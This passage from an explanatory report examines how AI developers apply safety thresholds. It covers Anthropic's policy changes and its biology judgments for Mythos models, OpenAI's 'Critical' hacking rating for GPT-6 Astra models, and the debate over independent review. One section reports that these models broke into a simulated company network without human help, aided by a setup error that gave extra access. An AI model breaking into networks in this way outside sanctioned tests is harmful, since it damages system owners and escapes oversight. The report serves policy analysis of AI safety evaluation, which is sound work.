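The company's reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This could well be true, but every competitor can say the same about the others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments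 that the company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic still withheld a model two months later. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Its policy sets no threshold for hacking, so it decided this case individually rather than by applying a rule. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI acted out of general caution, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic had evidence that Mythos could find serious flaws in essentially all major software.

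### Doubt about biological weapons

Anthropic has been less cautious about its higher biology threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either. MCNAIR (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, noted that the September judgment depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

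Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In 2025 Anthropic applied a threshold's safeguards when it was uncertain whether a model had crossed that threshold, but in 2026 uncertainty was no longer enough. The change probably had little immediate effect, because the company already had safeguards against help with known weapons, and its plan for the higher threshold is to extend similar ones to more uses. The choice of default would matter much more if Anthropic had to stop a release when a model crossed a threshold.

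### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

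OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite the rating. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for models rated "High" before release, and for models rated "Critical" during development as well. At the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate standards for those safeguards. OpenAI itself writes the standards that lift this apparent presumption of hazard. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic's policy now takes competitors into account.

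Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers, such as Meta, used thresholds to decide when to stop development or release, while Anthropic and OpenAI used them to decide when to strengthen safeguards. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models and reach opposite decisions. Many developers also left out the safety margins that European guidance calls for.

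### Who judges the evidence?

Developers mostly choose the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination". The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on how the company's risks compare with its competitors'.

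Singhal objects that this lets the party under scrutiny decide which risks are tolerable. Under the international standard for safety, tolerable risk depends on the values of society, not those of the manufacturer. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The Brookhaven panel illustrates the problem, since it was at first comfortable with a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth.

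Developers have a good reason to want some flexibility. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. But flexibility also lets a company redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic revised its higher biology threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before judging that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, and revised its threshold for automated research in April and July. It published the changes with explanations, and they may all have been improvements, but an independent judge would make that easier to believe.

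The companies accept much of this criticism. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI called for independent audits and for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

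For now, outside testing is mostly voluntary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons risks under agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models. METR also tested Mythos 5, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the company's human engineers at AI research.

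Anthropic requires a full outside review of its risk reports only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information, but they cannot stop a release.

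Even testers with that power would struggle to decide what a result meant. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's warning that its tests cannot "act as a 'certification' function". They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners succeed more often with the model's help.
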